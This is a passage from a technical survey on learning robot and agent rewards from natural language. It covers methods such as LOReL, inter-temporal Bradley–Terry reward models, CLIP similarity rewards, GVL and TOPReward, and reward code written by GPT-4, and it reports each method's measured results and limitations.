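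Later studies have tested parts of the claim. Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, used instructions people wrote for 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings. Exact planning didn't scale to this setting, so they adapted LC-RL to train a reward and a policy together by trial and error. In buildings absent from training, the adapted LC-RL succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 30.0% for policy cloning. Their own method, which also generates new instructions for routes the agent has taken, reached 35.7%.

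This result comes from a different kind of test, so it does not reverse the earlier one. All of these systems used an already trained policy in the new buildings instead of using the reward to learn a new one there. The instructions, 29 words long on average, also described routes, which makes cloning easier. Fu and colleagues had left out such directions because an agent given them does not have to plan its own route.

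Zhou and Small let their system train for another million steps in the new buildings, without expert demonstrations from those buildings, and its success rate rose to 49.1%. This supports the idea that an agent should keep learning where it is deployed. But the extra training also updated the reward model, using instructions the system generated, so the result doesn't show how well the original reward transferred.

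Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison, which does not involve language, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used small random worlds with 20 states and tested each method on 1,000 unseen variants in which actions had different effects. The score is how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour in the worst variant, so lower is better. A reward learned in a single environment scored 18.2, slightly worse than a cloned policy at 15.1. Rewards learned from ten dissimilar environments scored about 3.

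Most of that improvement came from the variety of the training environments. A method that imitates experts across varied environments, without learning a reusable reward, scored 4.9. Reward learning had a clearer advantage when some of the ten environments were much more alike than others: the imitation method scored 24.5, while a reward learner that chose where to ask for its next demonstration scored 12.6.

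Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory helps explain why variety matters. They proved that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the learned reward transfers to any other environment, whereas demonstrations from one environment guarantee this only for small changes to it. They also constructed a case where the two environments differ too little. The agent's actions have no effect in one and almost none in the other, so the expert's behaviour is so close to random that the opposite of the true reward explains it nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, an agent trained on the opposite reward would seek out what the expert avoids.

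By this standard, Fu and colleagues trained under favourable conditions because they used many different layouts. Their result should hold up best for a robot that has trained in varied homes and can map a new one before it starts planning. None of these later studies met the requirements for a retest, which are to give a frozen reward and a strong cloned policy the same human-written instructions in new buildings, and to count the practice the reward-based agent needs there.

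Hwang and colleagues found another weakness in LC-RL when they used a version of it as a baseline in experiments with a robot arm handing over a mug. With few demonstrations, the learned reward depended on irrelevant details, such as a laptop's position when the instruction was only about the table. They asked a language model which parts of the state mattered for each instruction, and penalised the reward model if its output changed when the other parts did. The baseline needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

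Besides using the instruction to interpret the demonstration, their system uses the demonstration to clarify instructions as vague as "Stay away". The language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and infers what the person was avoiding. It identified the intended meaning 76.4% of the time in tests with three possible objects.

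## Learning from behaviour that people have described or judged

In most of the experiments so far, a command came first and somebody then had to produce behaviour that carried it out. Researchers can also do the reverse, recording whatever a robot does and then asking people to describe the recording. Each description fits some behaviour in the data, and people can word it as they like.

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) had people steer a simulated robot arm around a table without any set task. Annotators watched clips of one or two seconds and wrote an instruction that would get the arm from the first frame to the last. Describing less than 1% of the data was enough, because the same network also learned from the other clips, using the last image of each clip as the goal. But they trained a policy to imitate the recordings, which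 makes sense only if the recorded actions are worth copying.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model using LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), a method they describe in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. LOReL can use recordings of a robot moving at random. If the arm accidentally bumps a drawer open, "open the drawer" still accurately describes what changed, even if the arm moved poorly.

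### How LOReL turns descriptions into a reward

LOReL's reward model is a classifier that takes the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction. It estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, whether the change from the first image to the current one carries out the instruction. It needs the first image because many instructions are relative to the starting state. For example, a single picture of a mug on a table doesn't show whether anyone has moved the mug to the right.

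Suppose an annotator has described an episode as "open the left drawer". Training uses that sentence in three kinds of example:

- **Positive:** the first and last images of the episode, in which the drawer goes from shut to open.
- **Negative from another episode:** the first and last images of an episode with a different description, such as "reach the stapler".
- **Reversed negative:** the two images from the positive example in the opposite order, so that the drawer goes from open to shut.

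The loss is the same cross-entropy as in AGILE. Some negatives are wrong, because two differently worded descriptions can mean the same thing. In the real-robot data, the two most common descriptions were "open the left drawer" (140 times) and "open left drawer" (101 times), and the sampling rule allows an episode of one to be used as a failure of the other. Nair and colleagues accepted this noise. The dataset is fixed, so the noise doesn't get worse during training the way AGILE's false negatives do.

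DistilBERT, a small language model trained on ordinary text, first converts the instruction into 768 numbers. LOReL leaves DistilBERT frozen. The hope is that "rotate" and "turn" already have similar representations, so the classifier can handle one after learning only the other.

LOReL chooses actions by planning with a second model instead of using a policy network. This model is trained on all the recordings, without their descriptions, to predict the images that would follow a sequence of actions. In simulation, the planner samples 200 sequences of 20 actions, predicts the final image for each, and scores those images with the reward model. It then samples new sequences similar to the best 10%. After three rounds, the robot carries out the best sequence. LOReL's planner uses a model learned from recordings, whereas Fu and colleagues' planner needed an exact map of the house.

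### Unfamiliar wording in simulation

Nair and colleagues recorded 50,000 episodes of random movement in a simulated scene with a drawer, a tap and two mugs. A program described each episode by comparing the objects' positions before and after, so all the training language was synthetic. The test used six commands, such as "turn faucet left", along with rephrased versions. Nine volunteers, who were asked to be creative, wrote some of the rephrased versions.

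| Wording of the command | Success with DistilBERT | Success with an encoder trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

With the volunteers' wording, LOReL's success rate fell by 10 percentage points, and that of the version without pretraining fell by 19 points, or nearly half. This is good evidence that a reward model trained on template commands can still handle human wording if its language encoder was pretrained on ordinary text.

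The test was fairly easy, though. Some of the rephrasings were odd ("Unclose the cabinet", "Twirl valve right"), but others, like "Turn the faucet to the left", were close to the original. All of them referred to six familiar changes in one familiar scene.

Nair and colleagues also gave the planner a picture of the goal instead of a command. When the planner compared images pixel by pixel, it did about as well as random movement, because it tried to match the arm's position in the picture and ignored the object. A command like "open drawer" doesn't specify where the arm should end up.

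### A real robot and a desk

For the real robot, Nair and colleagues took 3,000 episodes from another project, in which an arm had been learning tasks at a desk with two drawers and a cabinet. Crowd workers wrote 6,000 descriptions, two per episode, with 1,699 distinct wordings. They had to phrase each description as a command and include only what the robot had achieved. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were to write "Reach to the marker".

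In many episodes, workers wrote that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. Nair and colleagues removed these episodes, which left 1,600. When they kept them in, average success fell from 66% to 26%.

They also created more positive examples from the remaining data by pairing any image from the first quarter of an episode with any image from the last quarter. Some of these examples must be wrong, since the drawer may not have been open yet in the later image. Without them, success fell to 32%.

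The reversed pairs mattered just as much, but only for some tasks. Each figure below is the number of successes in ten trials.

| Command | LOReL | Without reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left drawer | 9 | 3 |
| Open the right drawer | 4 | 0 |
| Move the stapler | 5 | 0 |
| Reach the marker | 7 | 7 |
| Reach the cabinet | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 66% | 36% |

The whole difference comes from the three tasks in which the robot has to move something. Without reversed pairs, a classifier can do well in training by recognising which objects are in view. A reversed pair shows exactly the same objects, so the classifier has to learn the direction of the change. (In simulation, where the scene never varied and there was far more data, dropping the reversed pairs barely mattered.)

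The robot test used short, plain commands and left out most of the crowd's wording, but Nair and colleagues also tried two longer commands. With "Open the small black and white drawer on the left fully", the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. An opening of one inch counted as success, so the result shows only that the extra words did little harm, not that the model understood "fully".

### Why LOReL can't represent "slowly"

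LOReL scores behaviour using only the first and last images. A robot that eases a drawer shut therefore gets the same score as one that slams it, even if the instruction specifies a speed. More training examples wouldn't help, since the model never receives the images in between. "Move in a circle" has a similar problem, because an arm that finishes where it started looks as if it has done nothing.

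Nair and colleagues suggest training on full video clips. That would supply the missing information, but the training labels would also have to depend on how the robot moves. The more recent *RoboReward* bases its labels on the final state instead. It uses a language model to invent commands that a given robot video only partly satisfies, and the prompt requires each higher score to mean "a strictly closer final state to success". Training on such scores does little to teach a model the difference between a gentle movement and a rough one that ends in the same place.

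### Marking progress and mistakes in a playroom

After-the-fact descriptions are in people's own words, but they don't necessarily describe anything people would ask for. The crowd's descriptions included "Rub drawer handle" and "touch surface of table". DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team instead had people give instructions first and judge the behaviour afterwards.

The experiments in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* take place in a simulated house full of toys and furniture. A person gives tasks or asks questions, and an agent responds. Some people received a general prompt, such as "ask the other player to lift something", but chose their own words, and one of them asked for "2 water swimming objects".

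The team started with an agent that imitated human players, from its earlier paper *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Raters then watched recordings and marked the moments when the player made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", they were to give positive marks for picking up the duck and for entering the bedroom, and negative marks for picking up something else or knocking things over. The team collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 for each five-minute episode.

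The team's reward model compares two moments in the same episode. The team decided against having raters watch two episodes and choose the better one, because every episode had its own room layout, conversation and tasks, which made any two hard to compare.

The model computes a utility U from everything the player has seen and heard up to a given moment. Take an earlier moment with utility U₁ and a later one with utility U₂, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss depends on the marks between them:

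- If all the marks are positive, the loss is −log σ(U₂ − U₁), which is small when utility has risen.
- If all the marks are negative, the loss is −log σ(U₁ − U₂), which is small when utility has fallen.
- If there are no marks, the loss is proportional to (U₂ − U₁)², which keeps utility steady.
- If there are marks of both kinds, training skips the pair.

Suppose a rater gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the duck. The loss is 0.13 if the model's utility rises from 1 to 3 at that point, and 2.13 if it falls from 3 to 1. The team called this an inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model, after a standard formula for turning choices between two options into scores. Agents did worse when the reward model predicted the marks directly. Training also included some episodes with the wrong instruction attached.

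The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the duck should gain nothing. This works only if each drop lowers utility as much as each pickup raises it. The marks don't ensure that, because they give the direction of a change but not its size, and training skips any pair of moments that spans both a pickup and a drop.

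### What reinforcement learning added

Training with live human partners would have been too slow, so the team recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed what the person had said and done while the agent acted freely. The recorded person couldn't answer questions, so the agent couldn't learn to ask which ball the person meant. Imitation training continued alongside the reinforcement learning.

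The team used scripted commands of the form "put X next to Y" only for testing. Further imitation training had stopped improving performance on these commands, but adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The resulting agent also did better than an imitation agent more than twice its size. In live five-minute sessions, people judged 89% of its interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for human players in the same role, and it finished tasks faster than the imitation agent.

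The team also repeated the whole process for one kind of request, building towers. It collected 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and trained again. The agent from the second round scored higher than human players. Repetition helps because raters can judge only behaviour that has occurred, so the reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to the current agent's. Each update requires more human work, whereas AGILE updates its reward model automatically.

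The gains were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions. The team also warned that raters may focus on what is easy to see in the moment. An agent trained on their ratings might avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues measured how well models trained on human judgements from this playroom cope with new tasks. They trained on about 547,000 episodes that people had labelled as successes or failures. A detector designed for the playroom reached 80.6% accuracy on new episodes of familiar tasks. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 88% because they sometimes disagree. On unfamiliar tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when training had covered only arcs and triangles, the detector scored 49.9%. Flamingo, a vision-language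 model they trained further on the same data, scored 59.3% on these unfamiliar tasks.

A model trained on half a million judged episodes still could not recognise success at tasks it had never seen, and pretraining helped only a little. LOReL's experiment could not reveal this weakness because its volunteers reworded familiar tasks.

### Turning comments into training data

A mark shows when something went wrong but not what. People can easily explain the problem in a comment, and they can also comment on how the behaviour was carried out. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) used comments like "the robot should move faster" to learn what a particular user wants.

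Their system represents a trajectory as a list of numbers φ and a comment as another list ψ, and trains these representations so that φ + ψ represents the trajectory the user would have preferred. The reward model then learns to score φ + ψ above φ. It also learns to score φ + ψ above the results of adding comments the user could have made but didn't, on the assumption that people mention what matters most to them. In tests with a real robot, users rated the results 23.9% higher on average than those of a method that asked them to choose between two trajectories, and the process was 11.3% more time-efficient.

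*From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) uses a language model to convert comments into labels. In the main experiment, an agent crosses a grid in ten steps and should follow a path that only the human can see. The grid contains household objects as landmarks. After watching an attempt, one participant approved the first two steps and told the agent to pass above the clock next and then through the toilet.

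The language model (GPT-4o) receives the comment, the cells the agent visited and the positions of the landmarks. It first classifies the comment, because "to the left of the lamp is good" could be praise for a past step or advice for the next attempt. It then lists the relevant cells and labels each one 1 or 0. For the comment above, it should give a 1 to the first two cells on the agent's route, the cell above the clock and the cell with the toilet.

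The reward model keeps a running estimate for each cell. With the starting values in the study, the estimate is (0.5 + number of positive labels) / (1 + number of labels). It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one positive label, and returns to 0.5 if a negative label follows. The agent then takes the route with the highest total.

The study had 26 participants, who gave feedback four times in each experiment. When participants got no advice on how to write their comments, the agent's final error was statistically indistinguishable from its error when people chose between two routes. The language model could not use many of the comments. For example, one participant told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, but the language model had no information about either.

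Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then gave participants short guidelines, asking them to describe positions and say which were good or bad, and to avoid comparing attempts or giving directions like "turn right later". With the guidelines, the error fell to about a third of its original value, and the agent found the exact path in 25.5% of experiments. It never found it with comparisons or unguided comments. An agent that received the true reward for every cell it visited found the path in 25.0% of experiments.

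After one round, the guided comments worked even better than the true rewards. A comment can point to a cell the agent hasn't tried, while a true reward covers only the cells it has visited.

The translation was still unreliable. Only 70.6% of the labels from guided comments and 63.7% of those from comparisons were correct. When five language models translated the same comments, the labels that all five produced were correct 84% of the time, and those that only one produced were correct 43% of the time. Keeping only the labels that most models agree on would therefore remove many errors.

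The study gives only limited support to the idea that people can train agents by talking to them. Comments in people's own style worked no better than comparisons, and improved on them only after people adapted their language to the system. Later tests with a simulated arm and a Rubik's cube went well with ten comments each, but one of the researchers wrote the comments. Several of the cube comments also described the target outright, as five orange squares in an X.

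Neither of these reward models takes an instruction as input. Each is trained for one goal using people's comments, so training for a new goal requires new comments.

### What each kind of input costs and conveys

| What people provide | What it conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A description of a recorded episode | Which change the words refer to | How well the robot did it, and whether anyone would want it |
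| Marks on moments in an episode | When things got better or worse | The reason, and by how much |
| A choice between two attempts | Which attempt is better overall | Which part made the difference |
| A comment on one attempt | Which parts were good or bad, and what to try next | Anything the agent's data doesn't record |

Descriptions provide many training examples for little work, because each sentence is a positive example for its own episode and can serve as a negative example for any number of other episodes. LOReL needed 6,000 descriptions for five simple skills. The playroom marks took far more work, since the episodes add up to about 30,000 hours of play. But the marks cover a wide range of real requests, and they can reflect how a request was carried out, because the reward model receives the whole episode up to each moment.

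Comparisons and comments are harder to price. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues paid each participant $10 for about half an hour, or about 34 cents per piece of feedback across all the kinds they tested. But they compared methods by the number of interactions, not time. A comment, at 17 words on average, takes longer to give than a click, but a comparison requires watching two attempts instead of one.

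Models have since taken over some of this describing and judging. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) lists two projects in which a vision-language model wrote or assigned the after-the-fact descriptions, one of them in the playroom. *SIMA 2* (2025), on a later DeepMind agent that plays video games, replaced the millions of marks with scores from Google's Gemini model, which uses a rubric to rate a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The rubric partly covers how the agent carries out a task, because it penalises unnecessary actions. People contributed only a small set of comparisons, which the team used to adjust the rubric.

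In a game new to the agent, it at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and at all of them after training on its own scored attempts. However, Gemini's scores were also the measure of success, so this result doesn't show whether people would have agreed with them. A separate test provides better evidence. People gave the agent instructions, and it got much further through the game than before, far enough to build a shelter within an hour.

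## Getting a reward from a pretrained model without training one

Apart from the Gemini scores in *SIMA 2*, the rewards described so far came from examples or judgements that people had collected for the purpose. Pretrained models already relate words to images, video and program code, so researchers have also tried to get rewards directly from them. Such a model can measure how well an image matches a description, answer a question about a video, or write a reward function as a program. The agent still has to learn or plan its behaviour, but researchers don't train a reward model first.

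### Matching an image to a description

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training on captioned images makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption fits the image. The simplest reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where x comes from the description of the task and y from the current image. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* used an unmodified CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of language goals. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to teach poses to a simulated humanoid, with descriptions as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

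The difficulty is that success may raise the score only slightly. Suppose CLIP gives the following scores (the numbers are invented):

| Image | Match with "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Match with "a humanoid robot" | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.988 |
| Standing | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.970 |
| Standing closer to the camera | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.970 |

Kneeling raises the match with the task by 0.02, but stepping closer to the camera raises it by 0.03. Over an episode of 100 steps, an agent that stands for 50 steps and then kneels for 50 earns 26, while one that stands near the camera throughout earns 28. Training would therefore teach the agent to approach the camera. Multiplying the reward by 100 wouldn't help, because it would enlarge both differences by the same factor.

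Rocamonde and colleagues' correction uses a second description, the baseline, which covers the scene without the task. Let g, b and s be the lists for the task, the baseline and the image, each scaled to length 1. Let p be the point closest to s on the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, this is the plain cosine again, because ‖s − g‖² equals 2 − 2(s · g). With α = 1, the reward depends on the image only through s · g − s · b, which is how much better the image matches the task than the baseline. The last column of the table uses α = 1 and assumes a cosine of 0.9 between the two descriptions. Both standing images match the task 0.01 worse than the baseline, so they earn the same reward, and kneeling earns more.

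Rocamonde and colleagues recommend a partial correction because the line between the two descriptions may leave out something relevant to the task. Most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1.

Their main humanoid experiments used plain cosine similarity as the reward. An attempt counted as a success if one of the researchers judged that the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it. The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

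The success rate for kneeling depended heavily on how the scene looked. It was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

The size of the model also mattered. Rocamonde and colleagues tried four CLIP models on the kneeling task. The largest gave 100% success and the other three gave 0%, even though the rewards' agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size. Evidently, a reward can improve steadily for some time before an agent can learn anything from it.

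### Asking about shuffled frames

A single image doesn't show what happened before it, but models that accept video can take more of the attempt into account.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduces Generative Value Learning (GVL), which prompts Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each of 30 frames from a robot video. When the frames were in order, Gemini tended to give steadily rising numbers whatever the robot did, so GVL shuffles them to make the model use what each frame shows. The first frame stays in place as a reference point, because many videos are just as plausible when played backwards.

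Gemini generates its estimates one after another, with the earlier ones as input, which helps to keep them consistent. Ma and colleagues tested the estimates by ranking the frames by estimated progress and correlating that ranking with the true order. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, GVL scored 0.74, compared with −0.08 when Gemini estimated progress for each frame separately.

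LIV, a CLIP-style model further trained on videos of people, did no better than chance on robot videos with language goals. GVL did much better, but its scores depended heavily on the footage. It scored −0.01 on DROID, a household dataset in which many cameras had a poor view of the arm or the objects. On 250 difficult two-handed tasks, such as folding a dress, its median score was 0.12. Adding one worked example of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37.

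GVL can also detect failures. A failed attempt often contains repeated or aimless movements that are hard to put in order, so a low correlation suggests failure. In simulated tasks where the robot succeeded about half the time, this test was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. The test doesn't suit tasks like stirring or wiping, where the frames have no single correct order. GVL also needs the whole video, so it can score an attempt only after it ends.

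Ma and colleagues used the estimates to give more weight to the useful steps in demonstrations when training a real robot. Results improved on four of seven tasks, stayed the same on one, and got worse on two. On those two, opening a drawer and removing gears, the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly enough.

### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL works poorly with openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models understand the videos well enough but are bad at expressing progress as a number. Their method, TOPReward, shows the model the video so far, along with a statement that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and asks whether the statement is true. TOPReward doesn't wait for a written answer. It reads the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The reward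 at time t is

r(t) = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

Suppose the instruction is "put the pen in the cup". The probability might be 2% as the hand reaches for the pen, 20% when the pen is above the cup, and 60% once it is inside. The rewards are the natural logs of these probabilities, which are −3.9, −1.6 and −0.5.

To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards within each attempt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The three rewards become 0, 0.68 and 1. A failed attempt in which the probability only rises from 1% to 3% also reaches 1 after rescaling, so comparing attempts requires the original probabilities.

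Chen and colleagues also tried using the probability of the instruction's own words as the reward, which worked less well. They suspect that an apple in the video makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it. Image-text similarity can fail in the same way.

With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.94 with time on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark of real robot tasks, compared with 0.32 for GVL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a different collection of robot data, GVL scored 0.57 and TOPReward 0.43. One possible reason is that Gemini's interface puts every prompt into a chat format, which can sharply reduce TOPReward's accuracy.

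A score could rise over time without depending on the instruction, so Chen and colleagues also paired 150 videos of successful attempts with instructions for other tasks. This mismatch lowered the average final reward from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a probability about 29 times lower and shows that the reward depends on the instruction.

### Much lower scores on unseen scenes

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 976 videos from scenes that were not in any compared model's training data. The videos came from three institutions and showed several kinds of robot as well as human hands.

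| Method | Correlation of predicted progress with time | Ranking of better and worse attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The first column covers successful attempts only. The second compares the final rewards of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Its score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, TOPReward put about 57% of pairs in the right order and GVL about 60%, where guessing would get 50%. (Liang and colleagues' own model, fine-tuned to give rewards, scored 0.94 and 0.64.)

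These results are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' figures. Both teams ran TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B. Liang and colleagues used a linear correlation instead of a rank correlation, but that can't be the main reason for the difference, since TOPReward's linear correlation on Chen and colleagues' benchmark was also high, at 0.92. The new scenes may be harder. TOPReward is also sensitive to the exact format of the prompt, so small differences in how the two teams ran it could matter.

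The ranking results differ too. In Chen and colleagues' test of success detection, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. But that test covered only one type of robot and used a more elaborate score that combined several prompts.

Until someone has tested the method in a new scene, it is safer to assume the lower figures there. The ranking matters most for reinforcement learning, because a policy in training produces many failures and partial successes, and it has little to learn from if the reward orders these only slightly better than chance. TOPReward has been more useful with demonstrations that already show roughly the right behaviour. When Chen and colleagues used it to weight the steps of such demonstrations, a real robot improved on all six tasks, although they ran only ten trials of each.

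Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that scores from models not trained to give rewards are not calibrated measures of progress. These scores often need rescaling, a threshold or careful prompt wording before an agent can learn from them.

### From "open the drawer" to a reward function

A language model can also write the reward function that a programmer would otherwise write by hand. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, did this in two stages with GPT-4. Take the instruction "Open the drawer", for a simulated robot arm with a five-fingered hand. In the first stage, GPT-4 fills in a template that describes the motion: the palm should be close to the drawer handle, and the drawer should be open. In the second, it turns the description into code, using functions that the researchers provide:

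```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
```

The two lines amount to the reward

R = −w₁d² − w₂(1 − q)²,

where d is the distance from the palm to the handle in metres, q runs from 0 for a shut drawer to 1 for an open one, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. With weights of 5 and 1, chosen here for illustration, the reward is −1.45 when the drawer is shut and the hand is 30 centimetres away. It rises to −1 when the hand reaches the handle, to −0.25 when the drawer is half open, and to 0 when it is fully open.

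When GPT-4 skipped the first stage, it often left out the line about the palm. Without that line, the reward stays at −1 until the drawer moves, so it doesn't guide the hand towards the handle.

Yu and colleagues passed the reward to a controller that plans movements in a simulator, so they didn't have to train a policy either. Their system solved about 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a language model that called ready-made skills. It could also handle indirect requests, such as "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun", which requires knowing that the sun rises in the east. But GPT-4 could only combine and adjust reward terms that the researchers had written, and each type of robot needed its own template. The researchers also doubted that the system could handle requests like "walk gracefully", which are hard to describe in terms of movements.

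### Code without templates

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the whole reward function from the instruction and a short Python description of the robot, the objects and their properties. If the code failed to run, GPT-4 received the error message and corrected the code. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards roughly matched or outperformed policies trained on rewards written by experts.

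Xie and colleagues also used comments to resolve ambiguous instructions. When asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote a reward that led the robot to lie with the wrong side up. After receiving a comment about which way the torso should face, GPT-4 wrote new code, and the resulting policy did what the user wanted. The researchers wrote the comments in these tests after watching videos of the robot.

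*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaces most of the human checking with a search. It gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code without the reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and the system trained a policy on each one that ran. The system then sent the best candidate back to GPT-4 with a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Each search ran for five rounds, and five separate searches per task meant training up to 400 policies. Its rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 tasks.

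Eureka's programming is impressive, but it leaves the interpreter problem mostly unsolved because it needs a separate measure of success to choose the best candidate. Each benchmark task came with such a measure, which on 20 of the 29 tasks was an already written yes-or-no test. Eureka's main achievement was thus to turn a known test of success into a reward that is easier to learn from. Ma and colleagues also showed that people's written comments could guide the search, which is closer to what following a new instruction would require.

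*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, groups these three systems into one family, in which a language model writes the reward as code and an optimiser turns it into behaviour. *MLREF* (2026), a system that reuses parts of reward functions, still prompts the language model to build its reward function from variables in the environment.

### Instructions about order and manner

Many instructions cover more than the final result. In an example from *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), an agent in a simulated kitchen has to carry apples and eggs from a table to the sink. The user also wants it to alternate between the two, and to stay away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

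An ordinary reward r(s, a) can't express the first preference if the state doesn't record what the agent delivered last. It also struggles with the second, because the position of an agent with empty hands doesn't show whether it is on its way to an egg or an apple. Qian and colleagues therefore have the language model write two functions:

- The high-level reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), scores the choice of the next subtask o, given the state s and the previous subtask o⁻. It could add a point when the agent picks up an egg after delivering an apple.
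- The low-level reward, r_L(s, o, a), scores each action a during the current subtask. It could subtract points for being near the stool whenever that subtask involves an egg.

The system adds these to existing rewards for finishing the subtasks and the whole task. It discards code that doesn't run or refers to nonexistent variables, then trains policies and keeps those that still complete the task.

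In the apples-and-eggs kitchen, 62.5% of the remaining two-level rewards produced agents that followed both preferences as well as possible, while none of the single-function rewards did. When GPT-4o had to write a single function, it often referred to variables that didn't exist, or penalised being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an egg.

The comparison may be unfair, since adding the last delivery and the current subtask to the state would let a single function express the same preferences. A second kitchen task, about the order in which to chop vegetables, partly addresses this. A single function could express that preference, but it had to compute from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. Among the rewards that got the agent to complete the task, 10% of the single-function ones also got it to follow the preferred order, against 93% of the two-level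 ones. Viewers who didn't know which method had produced each video rated how well the agents followed the order, and the averages were 1.70 out of 5 for the single-function method and 4.47 for the two-level one.

Qian and colleagues tested the system only in simulation. They also supplied the list of subtasks and wrote the high-level and low-level preferences as separate sentences. A user's request would usually mix the two, so a person or a program would have to separate them.

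### What a reader can check in the code

A programmer can't tell from a CLIP score of 0.27 why it isn't 0.30. When the reward is written as code, they can see which variables affect it, test it on made-up states, and notice a missing term like the one for the palm.

For example, one reward function in *Eureka*, for turning an object in a robot hand, includes a term called `angular_velocity_penalty`. The term is zero while the object turns slowly, jumps to its maximum just above a threshold speed, and then shrinks as the object turns faster. A fast spin is therefore barely penalized, which is the opposite of what the name suggests. A careful reader can find this in a few minutes, but a search that keeps whatever leads to success won't necessarily remove it.

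But a real robot has to estimate d and q from its sensors. Yu and colleagues used an object detector, a depth camera and a printed marker on the table. Xie and colleagues estimated the positions of cubes using a depth camera and a model that outlines objects in images. If the detector mistakes a cupboard knob for the drawer handle, correct code will reward the robot for reaching for the knob, and reading the code won't reveal the mistake.

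However, a reward written as code can capture things that LOReL's pair of images could not. If the state includes speed, one line of code can reward doing a task "slowly". "Tidy" is much harder to reward because no state variable measures it.

### Comparing the three approaches

| | Image-text similarity | Questioning a vision-language model | Reward code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A clear, realistic image and a large enough model | Video with a good view of the task, and a carefully formatted prompt | Variables for everything the reward mentions |
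| Language it suits | Short descriptions of a visible result | Commands whose progress shows on video | Commands that translate into positions, speeds, order or other variables |
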